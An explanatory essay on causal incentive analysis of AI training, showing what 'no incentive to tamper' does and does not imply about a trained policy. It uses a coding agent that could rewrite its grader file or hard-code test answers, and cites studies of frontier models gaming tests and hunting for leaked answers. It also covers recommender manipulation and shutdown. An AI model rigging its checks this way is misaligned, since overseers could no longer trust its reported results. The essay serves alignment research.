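# Causal Incentive Claims About AI Training and What They Say About the Trained Policy

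## Influence diagrams, rewards and learned policies

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent decisions, the quantities the decision-maker wants to increase, and other relevant variables, and its arrows show which can affect which. Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1980s to help people make good decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), a paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied them to machine learning systems. It required every arrow to represent cause and effect, and used the graph to identify which variables a system could benefit from observing or controlling.

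Research on causal incentives often finds that a certain way of training an AI system gives it "no incentive" to tamper with its reward, manipulate its users or resist shutdown. The finding is based on an influence diagram, which describes the training setup. The model is the neural network this setup produces, and it goes on acting after training ends, often in situations its developers did not foresee. How much of the finding applies to the network is a separate question, which the word "incentive" makes easy to miss.

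A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In current systems it is usually a large neural network, whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, some process scores the result with a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm uses the reward to compute a *training update*, a small change to the weights. After enough updates, the engineers freeze the weights and release the policy. Nobody writes a goal into the network, but the policy may still steer reliably toward some outcome, including in situations it never met in training. That outcome is its *learned goal*. A policy may also have no learned goal. *Tampering* means influencing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the intended task.

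### A coding agent and its grader

The influence diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) have three kinds of node. Squares are decisions, diamonds are utilities (the numbers the agent is supposed to maximize), and circles are chance nodes, which cover everything else. A solid arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the variable it starts from can directly affect the one it points to. A dotted arrow into a square is an information link, which means that the variable it starts from is available to the policy at that decision. The arrows never form a loop.

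An influence diagram contains no quantities. An arrow means only that the second variable may depend on the first. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim, because it rules out direct influence whatever the quantities are. Everitt and colleagues point out that a diagram can therefore show that an agent has no reason to influence something, but can never show by itself that it has one. This is a large part of why these results are stated as "no incentive".

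Now take a coding agent in training. It receives a software repository with a bug in it and makes some edits, D. The edits affect the quality of the code, C. The repository also holds a grader file, T, a script that runs the tests and reports how many passed, and the agent can edit that file like any other. The reward, R, is the number the script reports. (A fuller drawing would add a circle for the bug report, with a dotted arrow into D.)

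```
D → C → R
D → T → R
```

The edits can affect the reward through the code or through the grader file. Suppose there are ten tests and the bug is hard. The best honest attempt produces code that passes seven, for a reward of 7. Tampering with the grader file so that it always reports ten gives a reward of 10, even though the code passes only two.

This is a simplified version of behavior seen in real models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes models that tried to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, and often succeeded. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same behavior, along with agents that reason explicitly about fooling the grader. The rate may be falling. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points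 to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

An obvious repair is to compute the reward with a second copy of the grader, kept on a machine the agent cannot reach. This removes the arrow from T to R. The arrow from D to T stays, because the agent can still change the file T in the repository.

```
D → C → R
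D → T
```

The edit that used to earn 10 now earns 2, because the protected copy runs the real tests on the real code. Rewriting T does not increase the reward in any case the diagram allows. This is what people mean when they say that a setup gives the agent no incentive to tamper with its grader.

In the repaired setup, the agent can still cheat through C. It can write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, which passes every test on the protected copy without fixing anything. Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, and they set aside most such gaming of a flawed reward function as a different problem. The claim about T can therefore be correct while the agent still hard-codes answers.

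A missing arrow is also a factual claim about the infrastructure, and somebody has to check it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) warns that modelers often assume the causal model without much justification, and that a wrong model leads to mistakes in the safety analysis. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers the defense that the causal relationships often follow directly from design choices. That seems about right for a grader behind file permissions, but it is much less convincing for a person's opinions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) doubts that anyone can separate a user's preferences from the user's beliefs cleanly enough to give each its own node.

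One of the main uses of these diagrams is to study manipulation, including manipulation of users' opinions. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a recommender system that chooses posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and also indirectly by changing the user's opinions, since a more emotional user may be easier to predict. The proposed fix has the same structure as the protected grader. The system is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so changes in the user's opinions no longer affect the reward. The paper adds that the prediction must be about the original user and must not include the effect of earlier posts.

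The standard illustration of reward tampering is a small grid world in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds. Some tiles set how much each object is worth, and the agent can change these values by walking onto the tiles. Everitt and colleagues find that an ordinary reward-maximizing agent does best by setting both values to +1 and then collecting both diamonds and rocks.

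Shutdown is the remaining large application. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) starts from the worry that a system with a badly specified objective might ignore or manipulate shutdown instructions to keep pursuing that objective. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies learners whose chosen actions are overridden, as happens in an interruption. It also cautions that its diagrams depict the causal structure that the learning algorithm optimizes, which may differ from the true structure of the process that generates the data. This caution applies well beyond overridden actions.

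### Three senses of "incentive"

"The model has no incentive to tamper" can mean at least three things.

An incentive claim can be a statement about what an optimal policy would gain. This is the formal sense, defined exactly in the next section. Roughly, there is an incentive if the effect on T of the policies with the highest possible expected reward in the diagram makes a difference to R. Checking this doesn't require training anything. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude side effects from their definition, which may surprise readers who take "incentive" in its everyday sense. For example, if the best fix for the bug involves renaming a function throughout the repository, and the grader file contains that function, then every optimal policy edits the grader file. Under this definition there is still no incentive to edit it, because that edit contributes nothing to the reward.

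An incentive claim can also be about what training updates reinforce. Carroll and colleagues informally say that an incentive for a behavior exists if the behavior increases the reward the system receives during training. *Selection pressure* is the expected tendency of updates to make a behavior more or less frequent. It depends on the reward, but also on whether the policy happens to produce the behavior during training and whether the learning algorithm attributes the higher reward to it.

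*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between an incentive existing and a learner acting on it. An incentive is *present* if the behavior would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would come to perform the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* by a learner that actually does so. A toy example in the paper shows that presence is not enough for pursuit. A predictor had to guess two random numbers with mean zero, so the intended answer was zero for both. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them reduced the future spread of the other, which made later guesses more accurate. Predictors trained with ordinary gradient descent, the usual method of computing updates, did not exploit this. Adding an outer loop that periodically copied the best-scoring learners over the worst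 could lead to high rates of exploitation. The loss function was the same with and without the outer loop, so a diagram showing only the predictor's choices and its loss would be the same in both cases.

Krueger and colleagues also note that removing an incentive for a behavior does not prohibit it. A recommender with no incentive to change its users' preferences may still change them, because it has no incentive to preserve them either.

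Finally, the sentence can describe what the trained system is trying to do, which is how most people outside the field will hear it. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" for cases where the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective, and they concede that nobody agrees on how to measure this. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already drawn the underlying distinction between what a system is optimized to do and what, if anything, it optimizes for. Its example is a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that keeps water in, and the cap does this without pursuing anything.

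Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would switch to a different policy if its actions had different effects. A possible test for the coding agent is therefore to change what editing T accomplishes and see whether its editing changes to match. If the agent keeps rewriting a grader file when doing so has no effect on anything, the behavior looks more like habit than scheming.

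All three senses apply to a recent experiment on real models. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) put frontier coding models into a hardened environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover it, even though the policies had nothing to gain from looking. They searched the repository's history for the official fix, inspected the version-control database, and searched the file system for a newer copy of the source or for hidden tests. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems. Gui attributes the behavior to past selection pressure, arguing that the models learned a shortcut in training environments that did leak the answer. That is plausible but remains an interpretation. These models also trained elsewhere, so the experiment cannot show how a policy would behave if it had trained with a protected grader from the start.

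### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues also supplied the two terms that researchers most often use to classify these problems. *Outer alignment* is the question of whether a policy that did as well as possible on the training objective would do what the designers intended. In the coding example, outer alignment fails if the highest-scoring edit rewrites the grader or hard-codes the test answers. *Inner alignment* is the question of whether the trained policy pursues the training objective, in new situations as well as on the training tasks. It fails if the policy has learned to aim at something else that happened to earn the same reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization when the policy pursues that other goal competently.

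(The original definition of inner alignment was narrower. Hubinger and colleagues applied it only to networks that internally search for outputs scoring high on some explicit objective. Many policies may do nothing so tidy, and the looser question about learned goals still makes sense for them.)

Moving the grader to a protected machine is a fix for outer alignment. Everitt and colleagues, who developed the method, say in their reward tampering paper that they focus "solely on outer alignment". They leave to future work the instrumental goals that arise from an agent's own intrinsic objectives.

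Applying the diagram to the deployed policy requires a further assumption, which Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) spell out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. Once the weights are frozen, the agent receives no more reward, and its utility becomes "a kind of fiction". They hold that the agent nevertheless acts as if it were optimizing its training reward, so incentives derived from that reward still predict its behavior. They defend this as an application of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as an agent with goals wherever doing so predicts its behavior well. This approach has considerable appeal because, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain on behalf of the Causal Incentives Working Group, incentives capture some of the forces that shape behavior without requiring anyone to understand the system's internal workings.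 But the diagram provides no evidence about whether a given policy does act as if it were optimizing its training reward, which is an empirical question.

To see where the assumption can break, suppose the coding agent's learned goal is that the grader file in the repository should report success. Call the success report G. The diagrams above are *training diagrams*, with the training reward at the end of the arrows. A *learned-goal diagram* of the same situation has the policy's learned goal there instead:

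```
D → C → G
D → T → G
```

The route through T is back, although the reward still comes from the protected copy. Such a policy could survive training if it never found out that it could rewrite T, or if fixing bugs was easier on the training tasks. It would then have fixed bugs and scored exactly as well as a policy that cared about working code. If it had found out early, it would have rewritten T, earned low rewards and probably lost the habit. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argue more generally that quite different motivations can all produce the behavior that training selects. Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for scoring well with a reward model. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen stresses that policies with identical behavior in training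 can therefore do radically different things once deployed.

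## What "no incentive to tamper" means formally

A causal influence diagram contains no quantities, so it cannot settle how much reward an edit to the grader file would earn. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues add the quantities and call the result a *structural causal influence model*. It has four parts:

- a causal influence diagram;
- a background variable for each node, standing for noise and whatever else the diagram leaves out;
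- a function for each node except the decision, which computes the node's value from its background variable and its parents (the nodes with arrows into it);
- a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another.

The model doesn't specify a function for the decision. The agent supplies that function, called the *policy*, which may involve some randomness. Given a policy, anyone with the model can calculate what happens and what would have happened under a different decision. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected total utility. The model doesn't include weights, training updates or learning algorithms.

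### The definition

An incentive claim concerns one variable, so the definition has to isolate the part of a decision's effect that passes through that variable. Let X be the variable, U the total utility, and d some alternative decision. `X_d` is the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. `U_{X_d}` is the utility if X alone took that value, while the agent's actual decision kept all its other effects. This is a *nested counterfactual*, because the result of one hypothetical change goes into another. Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, suggest picturing an agent with two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. There is an incentive on X if the copy that acts through X affects utility.

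Definition 17 of *Agent Incentives* puts this in symbols. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X, given what the agent observes, if for all optimal policies

```
E[ U_{X_d} | observations ]  ≠  E[ U | observations ]
```

The formula does not specify d. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier version that does, requiring only one alternative decision that makes the two sides differ.

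Suppose the coding agent can make only two edits. The honest edit passes seven tests, and the tampering edit passes two but rigs the grader file to report ten. If the reward comes from the grader file in the repository, tampering is optimal and gets a reward of 10. If we then replace only the grader file, T, with the one the honest edit would have left, a genuine grader runs on the bad code and the reward falls to 2. Because the reward changes, there is an incentive on T. If we instead keep the rigged grader and replace only the code, C, with the honest edit's code, the reward is still 10, so in this model there is no incentive on the quality of the code.

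Computing the reward with a protected copy of the grader reverses both results:

| Where the reward comes from | Optimal edit | Reward | Reward if only T came from the other edit | Reward if only C came from the other edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader file in the repository | Tampering | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Protected copy | Honest | 7 | 7 | 2 |

### The path criterion and its proof

Nobody has the functions and probabilities needed to build a table like this for a real system. Under Theorem 18, the diagram alone can rule out an instrumental control incentive but cannot confirm one. A diagram with a single decision D *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from D to a utility node U that passes through X. "Admits" means that at least one choice of functions and probabilities for that diagram produces the incentive.

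To prove that no path means no incentive, suppose no path leads from D through X to a utility node. Then either no path leads from D to X, or no path leads from X to any utility node, because if both paths existed, joining them would give the path we assumed was missing.

If no path leads from D to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent decides, so `X_d` equals X and setting X to `X_d` changes nothing. If no path leads from X to utility, then utility is the same whatever value X takes. In both cases `U_{X_d}` equals U, so their expectations are equal and there is no incentive.

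The repaired coding setup contains an example of each case. A protected copy of the grader, which the agent cannot edit, determines the reward. The agent can still edit the grader file in the repository, but that file no longer affects the reward.

The equality holds for every policy, optimal or not, and for every value of the background variables, which is much stronger than the absence of an incentive. Without a path, influencing X doesn't change any policy's utility in any single case, so it doesn't change the average either. Neither an unskilled policy early in training nor an optimal one gains utility from its influence on T.

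The other half of the theorem establishes only that a path makes an incentive possible in some model with that diagram. To prove this, Carey and colleagues construct a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the node before it, and everything else is 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X took the value it would have had under decision 0, the utility would drop to 0, so there is an incentive on X in this model. Other models with the same diagram may have none. In the unprotected coding setup, for example, C lies on a path to the reward, but the table shows no incentive on it.

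Carey says in his thesis that it is still unknown how often an incentive is present when the diagram permits one. He suggests that a proof might resemble the known result that variables are almost always statistically dependent when a graph allows them to be.

People who use the theorem sometimes confuse its two halves. Carroll and colleagues treat an incentive as existing whenever the path does. *MONA* (2025) uses Theorem 18 to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with a training method that scores each action on its immediate reward and on an overseer's approval. It concludes that an ordinary agent "has" a control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has none beyond the current step. The missing paths establish the claim about the MONA agent. For the ordinary agent, the diagram establishes only that such incentives are possible, though they probably do exist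 in most realistic environments.

### Posts, opinions and clicks

*Agent Incentives* also contains a small model of the recommender system that earns reward for clicks. The decision D is whether to show political or apolitical posts, O is the user's opinions, and U is the clicks.

The paper gives no numbers, so suppose that apolitical posts get five clicks. Political posts get four clicks if the user's opinions stay as they are now, but six once the posts have polarized the user. The optimal policy is then to show political posts, which gets six clicks. The nested counterfactual `U_{O_d}` pairs the political posts with the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, which gives four clicks. Because this differs from the six clicks under the optimal policy, there is an incentive on the user's opinions.

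The user's *original* opinions also affect clicks, and a recommender that could choose them would do better. Decision analysts say such a variable has positive *value of control*. But there is no path from the posts to the original opinions, so there is no instrumental control incentive on them. Carey and colleagues introduced their definition partly to exclude such cases. Under value of control, the older concept, a chess program always had an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring it about.

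The redesign rewards the predicted clicks of the original user. Political posts score four and apolitical posts score five, so apolitical posts are optimal. If the user's opinions became polarized, the score would still be five. The diagram still has an arrow from posts to influenced opinions, but no path leads from those opinions to the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks, so it keeps choosing posts that people like.

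Now suppose that the original user would click on six political posts, with everything else unchanged. The redesigned recommender shows political posts, and the user becomes polarized as before. The recommender still has no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, because the polarization adds nothing to its reward.

### Side effects, penalties and the choice of diagram

A training setup can therefore reward a policy that reliably changes X while giving it no incentive to change X. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) say that removing an incentive leads to safe outcomes only if the variable is *stable*, meaning that unmotivated side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They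 add that proving stability is an open problem. A grader file in a repository doesn't seem very stable, since one careless search-and-replace can break it.

Carey defines a broader concept for such cases. There is an *impact incentive* on X if every optimal policy moves X more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would leave it, for whatever reason. A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if X and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, even when they lie on separate branches. The repaired coding diagram admits one on T because the agent's edits affect T on one branch and the reward on the other. Protecting the grader rules out an instrumental control incentive on T but leaves an impact incentive possible. File permissions that stop the agent from writing to T would rule out both.

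The path criterion also doesn't show an incentive's strength or direction. An incentive worth a thousandth of a point looks the same in the diagram as one worth the whole reward, and the definition requires only that two expected utilities differ, regardless of which is higher. Suppose the developers keep the protected grader and add a penalty of five points for any change to T. The honest edit still earns 7. If the grader file were instead as the tampering edit would have left it, the reward would be 2, so there is now an instrumental control incentive on T. In everyday language, the agent has a reason to leave the file alone. Carey makes the same point about penalties on a system's impact in general, saying that they create an incentive to control the variable to keep it near its baseline.

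The agent need not gain from what it does to X. Suppose the best fix passes nine tests but renames a function in the grader file T, any change to T loses one point, and no other fix passes more than seven tests. The optimal policy chooses the best fix and earns 8. It would earn 9 if T alone were left unchanged, so the definition is met even though the edit to T lowers the agent's score.

Any of these results can change with the diagram, and observational data can't always show which diagram is right. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* gives an example with one decision D, which is 0 or 1, and a variable X that copies it. In one model the utility is X + D, and in the other it is 2D. The two models produce the same observations whatever policy the agent follows, but only the first has an arrow from X to utility and an incentive on X. Telling them apart requires changing X directly while holding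 D fixed. For the coding agent, that means editing the grader file by hand, without changing the code, and checking whether the reward changes.

People who agree on how a system works can still choose different utility nodes for its diagram. Carey describes a system that uses Q-learning, a method that learns an estimate of future reward for each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the reward, the next state of the environment lies on a path to it, and the diagram admits an incentive on that state. If the utility node is the estimate, influence on the next state is only a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same physical system, and any harmful influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward. So "no incentive" can be true of one component even when it is false of the whole system.

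Theorem 18 also assumes a single decision, whereas a coding agent may make hundreds in one task. Carey extends it by treating all the other decisions as chance nodes. If there is still no path, there is no incentive at that step, whatever the policy does elsewhere. If there is a path, the incentive can depend on what the policy does at other steps. His example is a lock with two dials and the combination 9-9. There is an incentive on the position of the second dial if the first is at 9, but not if the first is at 8, because then the lock stays shut wherever the second is set. Similarly, if an agent has to change a file's permissions before it can rig the grader, the incentive to rig it depends on whether the policy changes those permissions.

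Carey's thesis ends by discussing limitations of the approach. Applying the criteria requires knowing the causal structure, which he suggests may be why only a handful of later papers have used incentive concepts in experiments. A redesign that removes an incentive may also make the system perform worse. The criteria detect whether an incentive is present but not how strong it is, and many of the things people care about, such as whether a system obeys a shutdown instruction, depend on exactly how one variable responds to another. He recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts and then looking for applications.

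The remaining limitation is that the nested counterfactual `U_{X_d}` combines the consequences of two decisions that cannot both happen, so in general no experiment can measure it without further assumptions. This doesn't matter when a missing path already shows that there is no incentive, but it is a problem for measuring how strong an incentive is.

All three limitations would remain even if every trained system pursued exactly the utility in its diagram.

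### Four statements that "no incentive" can stand for

Someone who hears that a coding agent has no incentive to tamper with its grader file might take away any of the following, where X is the file:

- **(a)** Influence on X adds nothing to the reward.
- **(b)** Training updates do not favor influencing X for its effect on the reward.
- **(c)** The trained policy will not influence X.
- **(d)** The trained policy has no goal that influencing X would serve.

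Theorem 18 establishes (a) if the diagram is correct and the utility node is the training reward. It does not establish any of the later items on the list without extra premises.

Reaching (b) requires a premise about the learning algorithm, because the model contains no updates. The premise is often easy to accept, particularly if the algorithm computes its updates only from the reward in the diagram. But it can fail, as it did when Krueger and colleagues added an extra selection loop to their predictors.

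Statement (c) can be false even of an optimal policy. Suppose the coding agent can also make a third edit, which fixes the bug as well as the honest edit does but also rigs the grader file in the repository. Both edits receive a reward of 7 from the protected copy. Because there is no path from T to the reward, tampering doesn't change the reward, and a policy that fixes the bug and tampers is as optimal as one that only fixes the bug. Something other than the reward therefore determines what the policy does to T.

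That something else could be a habit from an earlier environment, which is how Gui explains the models that looked for leaked answers in a setup that had none. It could also be imitation. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models trained on internet text seem to pick up manipulative ways of writing from the text itself, so the objective alone is a poor guide to what a system will do. Even an untrained, randomly initialized network could behave manipulatively by chance, although the probability is minute. Still, they expect a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives. If they are right, establishing (a) removes a major cause of the behavior but leaves others in place.

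Statement (d) is about the policy's own goal, and it is false for the policy that aims at a success report from the repository's grader. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes this situation using two utilities, one that observers see in the training data and a correlated proxy that the system may have internalized. Observers can't calculate how far the proxy departs from the utility they see because they have no access to the proxy. If pursuing the proxy served the system well in training, the two will typically be related, and in sufficiently constrained settings this could in principle bound the system's behavior in new situations. It may therefore be possible to get from (a) to (d), but only with assumptions about the policy that no training diagram contains.

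Either of (c) and (d) can also hold without the other. A policy may have a goal that rigging the file would serve but never rig it, because it lacks the skill or expects somebody to notice. A policy with no such goal may overwrite the file by accident.

### Claims about agents and claims about training

The researchers who developed this theory sometimes describe it in terms of what an agent wants or thinks. Everitt and colleagues limit their paper on reward tampering to outer alignment, but they also write that agents of one design "only want to make the user-provided data more informative". *Agent Incentives* says that the redesigned recommender "would view any modification of user opinions as irrelevant" to its performance. In its introduction, the Causal Incentives Working Group promises to show "what the agent wants to know and what it wants to control". Farquhar and colleagues are more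 guarded and put "wants" in quotation marks.

In decision theory, an agent is whatever chooses a policy to maximize the utility node. Saying that it "doesn't want" to influence T can therefore be reasonable shorthand for the claim that if a system maximizes this utility, influencing T is of no use to it. Some designs maximize the utility by construction. Several agents in the reward-tampering paper are planners that simulate possible futures and score them with an explicit reward function, so the utility node corresponds to a part of the program. The paper's claim that its designs are robust to arbitrary increases in capability is reasonable, since a better optimizer of the same reward still has nothing to gain from tampering.

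A defender can extend this to trained networks. Carey and colleagues assume only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals, and they present the result as an imperfect prediction. Carey's thesis suggests that one could study the optimal policies to learn a fully trained model's incentives. A claim about optimal agents predicts the trained model's behavior fairly well if training gets close to an optimal policy and the policy continues to act as though it were maximizing the reward. But the argument about capability reverses if the network has learned a different goal. For example, if a policy aims at a success report from the repository's grader, greater capability makes it more likely to find the route through T.

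On the other reading, the diagram describes a way of training, and "the agent" is a convenient name for what the training rewards. Carey and colleagues support this reading too. They say the virtue of an incentive-based approach to fairness is that it can assess "a whole training regime" instead of individual trained models, and they hope to find regimes "likely to generate models with desirable properties". This reading fits neural networks better, because developers write the reward but not the goal. Its drawback is that most people who ask about tampering want to know about the model they are about to release. It also needs an extra premise, because Theorem 18 is not about training or networks. That premise is much easier to check than one about a network's goal, because it concerns a learning algorithm that the developers chose and can inspect.

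Carey's thesis also defines *intent*, which concerns the agent itself. Roughly, an agent intends to influence X if the effect on X is part of why it prefers its policy to some alternative. The graphical test is the same as for an incentive, a path from D through X to U, but the diagram must represent what the agent believes rather than what is true. Suppose a policy cares only about reward but wrongly believes that the file in the repository still determines that reward. The path through T is intact in the diagram of its beliefs, so it tampers intentionally, even though the actual setup gives it no incentive to do so.

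## From the diagram to the training update

Whether training makes tampering more or less common depends on the updates, which the training diagram leaves out. For a single yes/no choice, calculating their effect takes only a few lines.

### The gradient on a choice to tamper

Suppose that in each episode the coding agent makes a separate choice about whether to rig the grader file, and that it tampers with probability q. A network produces such a probability from a number called a *logit*, here θ, which can take any value:

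```
q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))
```

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a logit of about −3.9 gives 2%. The slope of the probability q with respect to the logit θ is q(1 − q), so a small change in the logit moves the probability most when q is 50% and hardly at all when the policy nearly always makes the same choice.

*Policy-gradient* methods, which are standard for language models, change the weights in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. The expected reward here is

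```
E[R] = q · E[R | tamper] + (1 − q) · E[R | no tamper]
```

Because θ affects only this one choice, the two conditional expectations stay fixed when θ changes. The gradient on the logit is then the slope of q times the difference between them:

```
dE[R]/dθ = q(1 − q) · ( E[R | tamper] − E[R | no tamper] )
```

The learning algorithm runs episodes and records rewards without access to these expectations. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, changes θ in proportion to the reward times (1 − q) after an episode with tampering, and the reward times −q after an episode without it. The agent tampers in a fraction q of episodes, so the average change is proportional to q(1 − q)·E[R | tamper] minus (1 − q)q·E[R | no tamper], which is the same expression.

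Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's starting point shapes its later training, derives the formula for any number of actions. The update to an action's logit is the action's probability times its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. With two actions, the advantage of tampering is (1 − q) times the difference in reward, which gives the formula above.

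Suppose the agent fixes 60% of bugs, earns 1 for a reported success and 0 otherwise, and tampers in 2% of episodes. Then q(1 − q) is 0.0196.

| Where the reward comes from | Average reward with tampering | Average reward without | Expected gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader file in the repository | 1 | 0.6 | +0.0078 |
| Protected copy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Protected copy, minus 0.5 for tampering | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.0098 |

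Protecting the grader removes the pressure to tamper more but creates no pressure to tamper less, so an agent that starts with a 2% tampering rate keeps it, apart from noise. To lower the rate, the developers have to make tampering affect the reward again, as the penalty does.

The gradient also shows why rare behaviors change slowly. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the agent with the unprotected grader needs about 140 updates to go from tampering 2% of the time to 50%, and it spends almost half of them getting from 2% to 4%. If it had started at 0.02%, it would need about 12,500. Penalties are slow for the same reason. The penalty in the table takes about 100 updates to halve the rate from 2% to 1%, and about 200 more to halve it again. (*Physics of RL*, a toy model of how reward-seeking spreads, also gives a large role to how likely a behavior is at the start.)

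The training pressure depends on the current policy, whereas an incentive is formally defined only in terms of optimal policies. Suppose every bug in training has a fix, and the agent can either rig the grader file or leave it alone. An honest policy that fixes every bug earns 1 each time and would gain nothing by rigging the file. Since that policy is optimal, there is no instrumental control incentive on the file, even with the grader in the repository. But an agent that fixes only 60% of bugs still gets a gradient of +0.0078 toward tampering. The absence of a path in the diagram is a much better guide to training than the absence of an incentive in a particular model, because it covers unskilled policies too.

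### Noise and shared weights

Individual updates can be nonzero even when the expected gradient is zero. Training algorithms commonly subtract the average reward before computing an update, which reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. With the protected grader, an episode in which the agent tampers pushes the logit up by 0.39 if the agent also fixes the bug and down by 0.59 if it doesn't. These pushes cancel over many episodes because successes are more common than failures, but a batch of 50 episodes contains only one case of tampering on average. The tampering rate therefore drifts, and two runs from the same starting point can end with different rates.

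The calculation also assumed that tampering has its own logit. Suppose instead that the policy chooses among three complete behaviors: fix the bug honestly, fix it and also rig the file, or fail. Both fixes earn 1 from the protected grader, so their advantages are equal. But each behavior's update is its advantage times its probability, so the more common fix gets the larger push. Geodesic calls this "rich-get-richer" and proves that, with exact gradients, the probability ratio between two equally rewarded best actions keeps growing in favor of the one that started out more likely.

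For the coding agent, this happens to reduce tampering. If 2% of successful fixes include tampering at the start, that share falls to about 0.25% as the success rate rises from 60% to 99%. If most successful fixes had included tampering at the start, the share would have risen instead. The file has no path to the reward in either case, so the grader isn't causing the change.

A real network shares its weights among all its behaviors, and neither version describes it exactly. Geodesic presents its models as illustrations and says they don't prove that language models will show the same effects. But its update rule matches GRPO, a common method for training language models, if GRPO takes one step per batch and doesn't rescale the advantages.

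Geodesic also simulates a case where a hack earns more reward than honest work. Honest work earns 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, and the hack always earns 1. If hacking is rare enough at first, the policy learns honest work, and for a while the reward curve looks excellent. With enough further training, it switches to the hack. When the simulation estimates gradients from small samples, even a policy that rarely hacks at first may happen to try the hack early and have it reinforced. A low rate of tampering after a short run is therefore weak evidence that the training setup doesn't reward tampering.

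### Tampering as a side effect

Shared weights can also make tampering more common even when no path leads from the grader file to the reward. Suppose the agent has two working styles. In the forceful style, it makes large changes across the repository, fixes the bug 80% of the time, and alters the grader file 10% of the time. In the careful style, it makes small edits, fixes the bug 50% of the time, and alters the grader file 1% of the time. The reward comes from the protected copy and is given only for real fixes.

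If the agent starts out forceful in 20% of episodes, the gradient on the choice of style is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.5) = +0.048. Training favors the forceful style until the agent uses it almost always, and tampering goes along with it:

| Share of forceful episodes | Success rate | Tampering rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 65% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% |

The tampering rate more than triples, although there is never an incentive to tamper. Restoring the grader file before scoring would not change any reward.

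Training logs could easily mislead here. Suppose that, within each style, tampering with the file does not affect whether the fix works. At the start, episodes with tampering still succeed 71% of the time, compared with 56% for episodes without it, because most of the tampering comes from the more successful style. Putting those two figures into the gradient formula would suggest that training rewards tampering, but the formula applies only when the agent can change whether it tampers without changing anything else. If each style had its own tampering logit, the gradient on both logits would be zero.

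A penalty of 0.5 for tampering would hardly affect the choice of style. The forceful style would earn 0.75 on average and the careful style 0.495, so training would still favor the forceful one. Instead, the penalty would slowly make the agent alter the file less often within each style.

Philosophers of biology mark this distinction with the terms *selection of* and *selection for*. As Sober (2008) defines them in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, there is selection of a trait if individuals with the trait have higher average fitness than those without it. There is selection for a trait only if having it causes them to survive and reproduce better. He illustrates this with a children's sorting toy that has round holes. If all the round marbles are red and the others are some other color, only red marbles fall through, but they do so because of their shape, so there is selection of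 red marbles and selection for roundness.

In the coding example, there is selection for fixing bugs and selection of tampering. If the grader were unprotected, there would also be selection for tampering. The terms fit training well because they describe a current population, here the episodes the policy produces, and we can apply them without knowing what an optimal policy would do.

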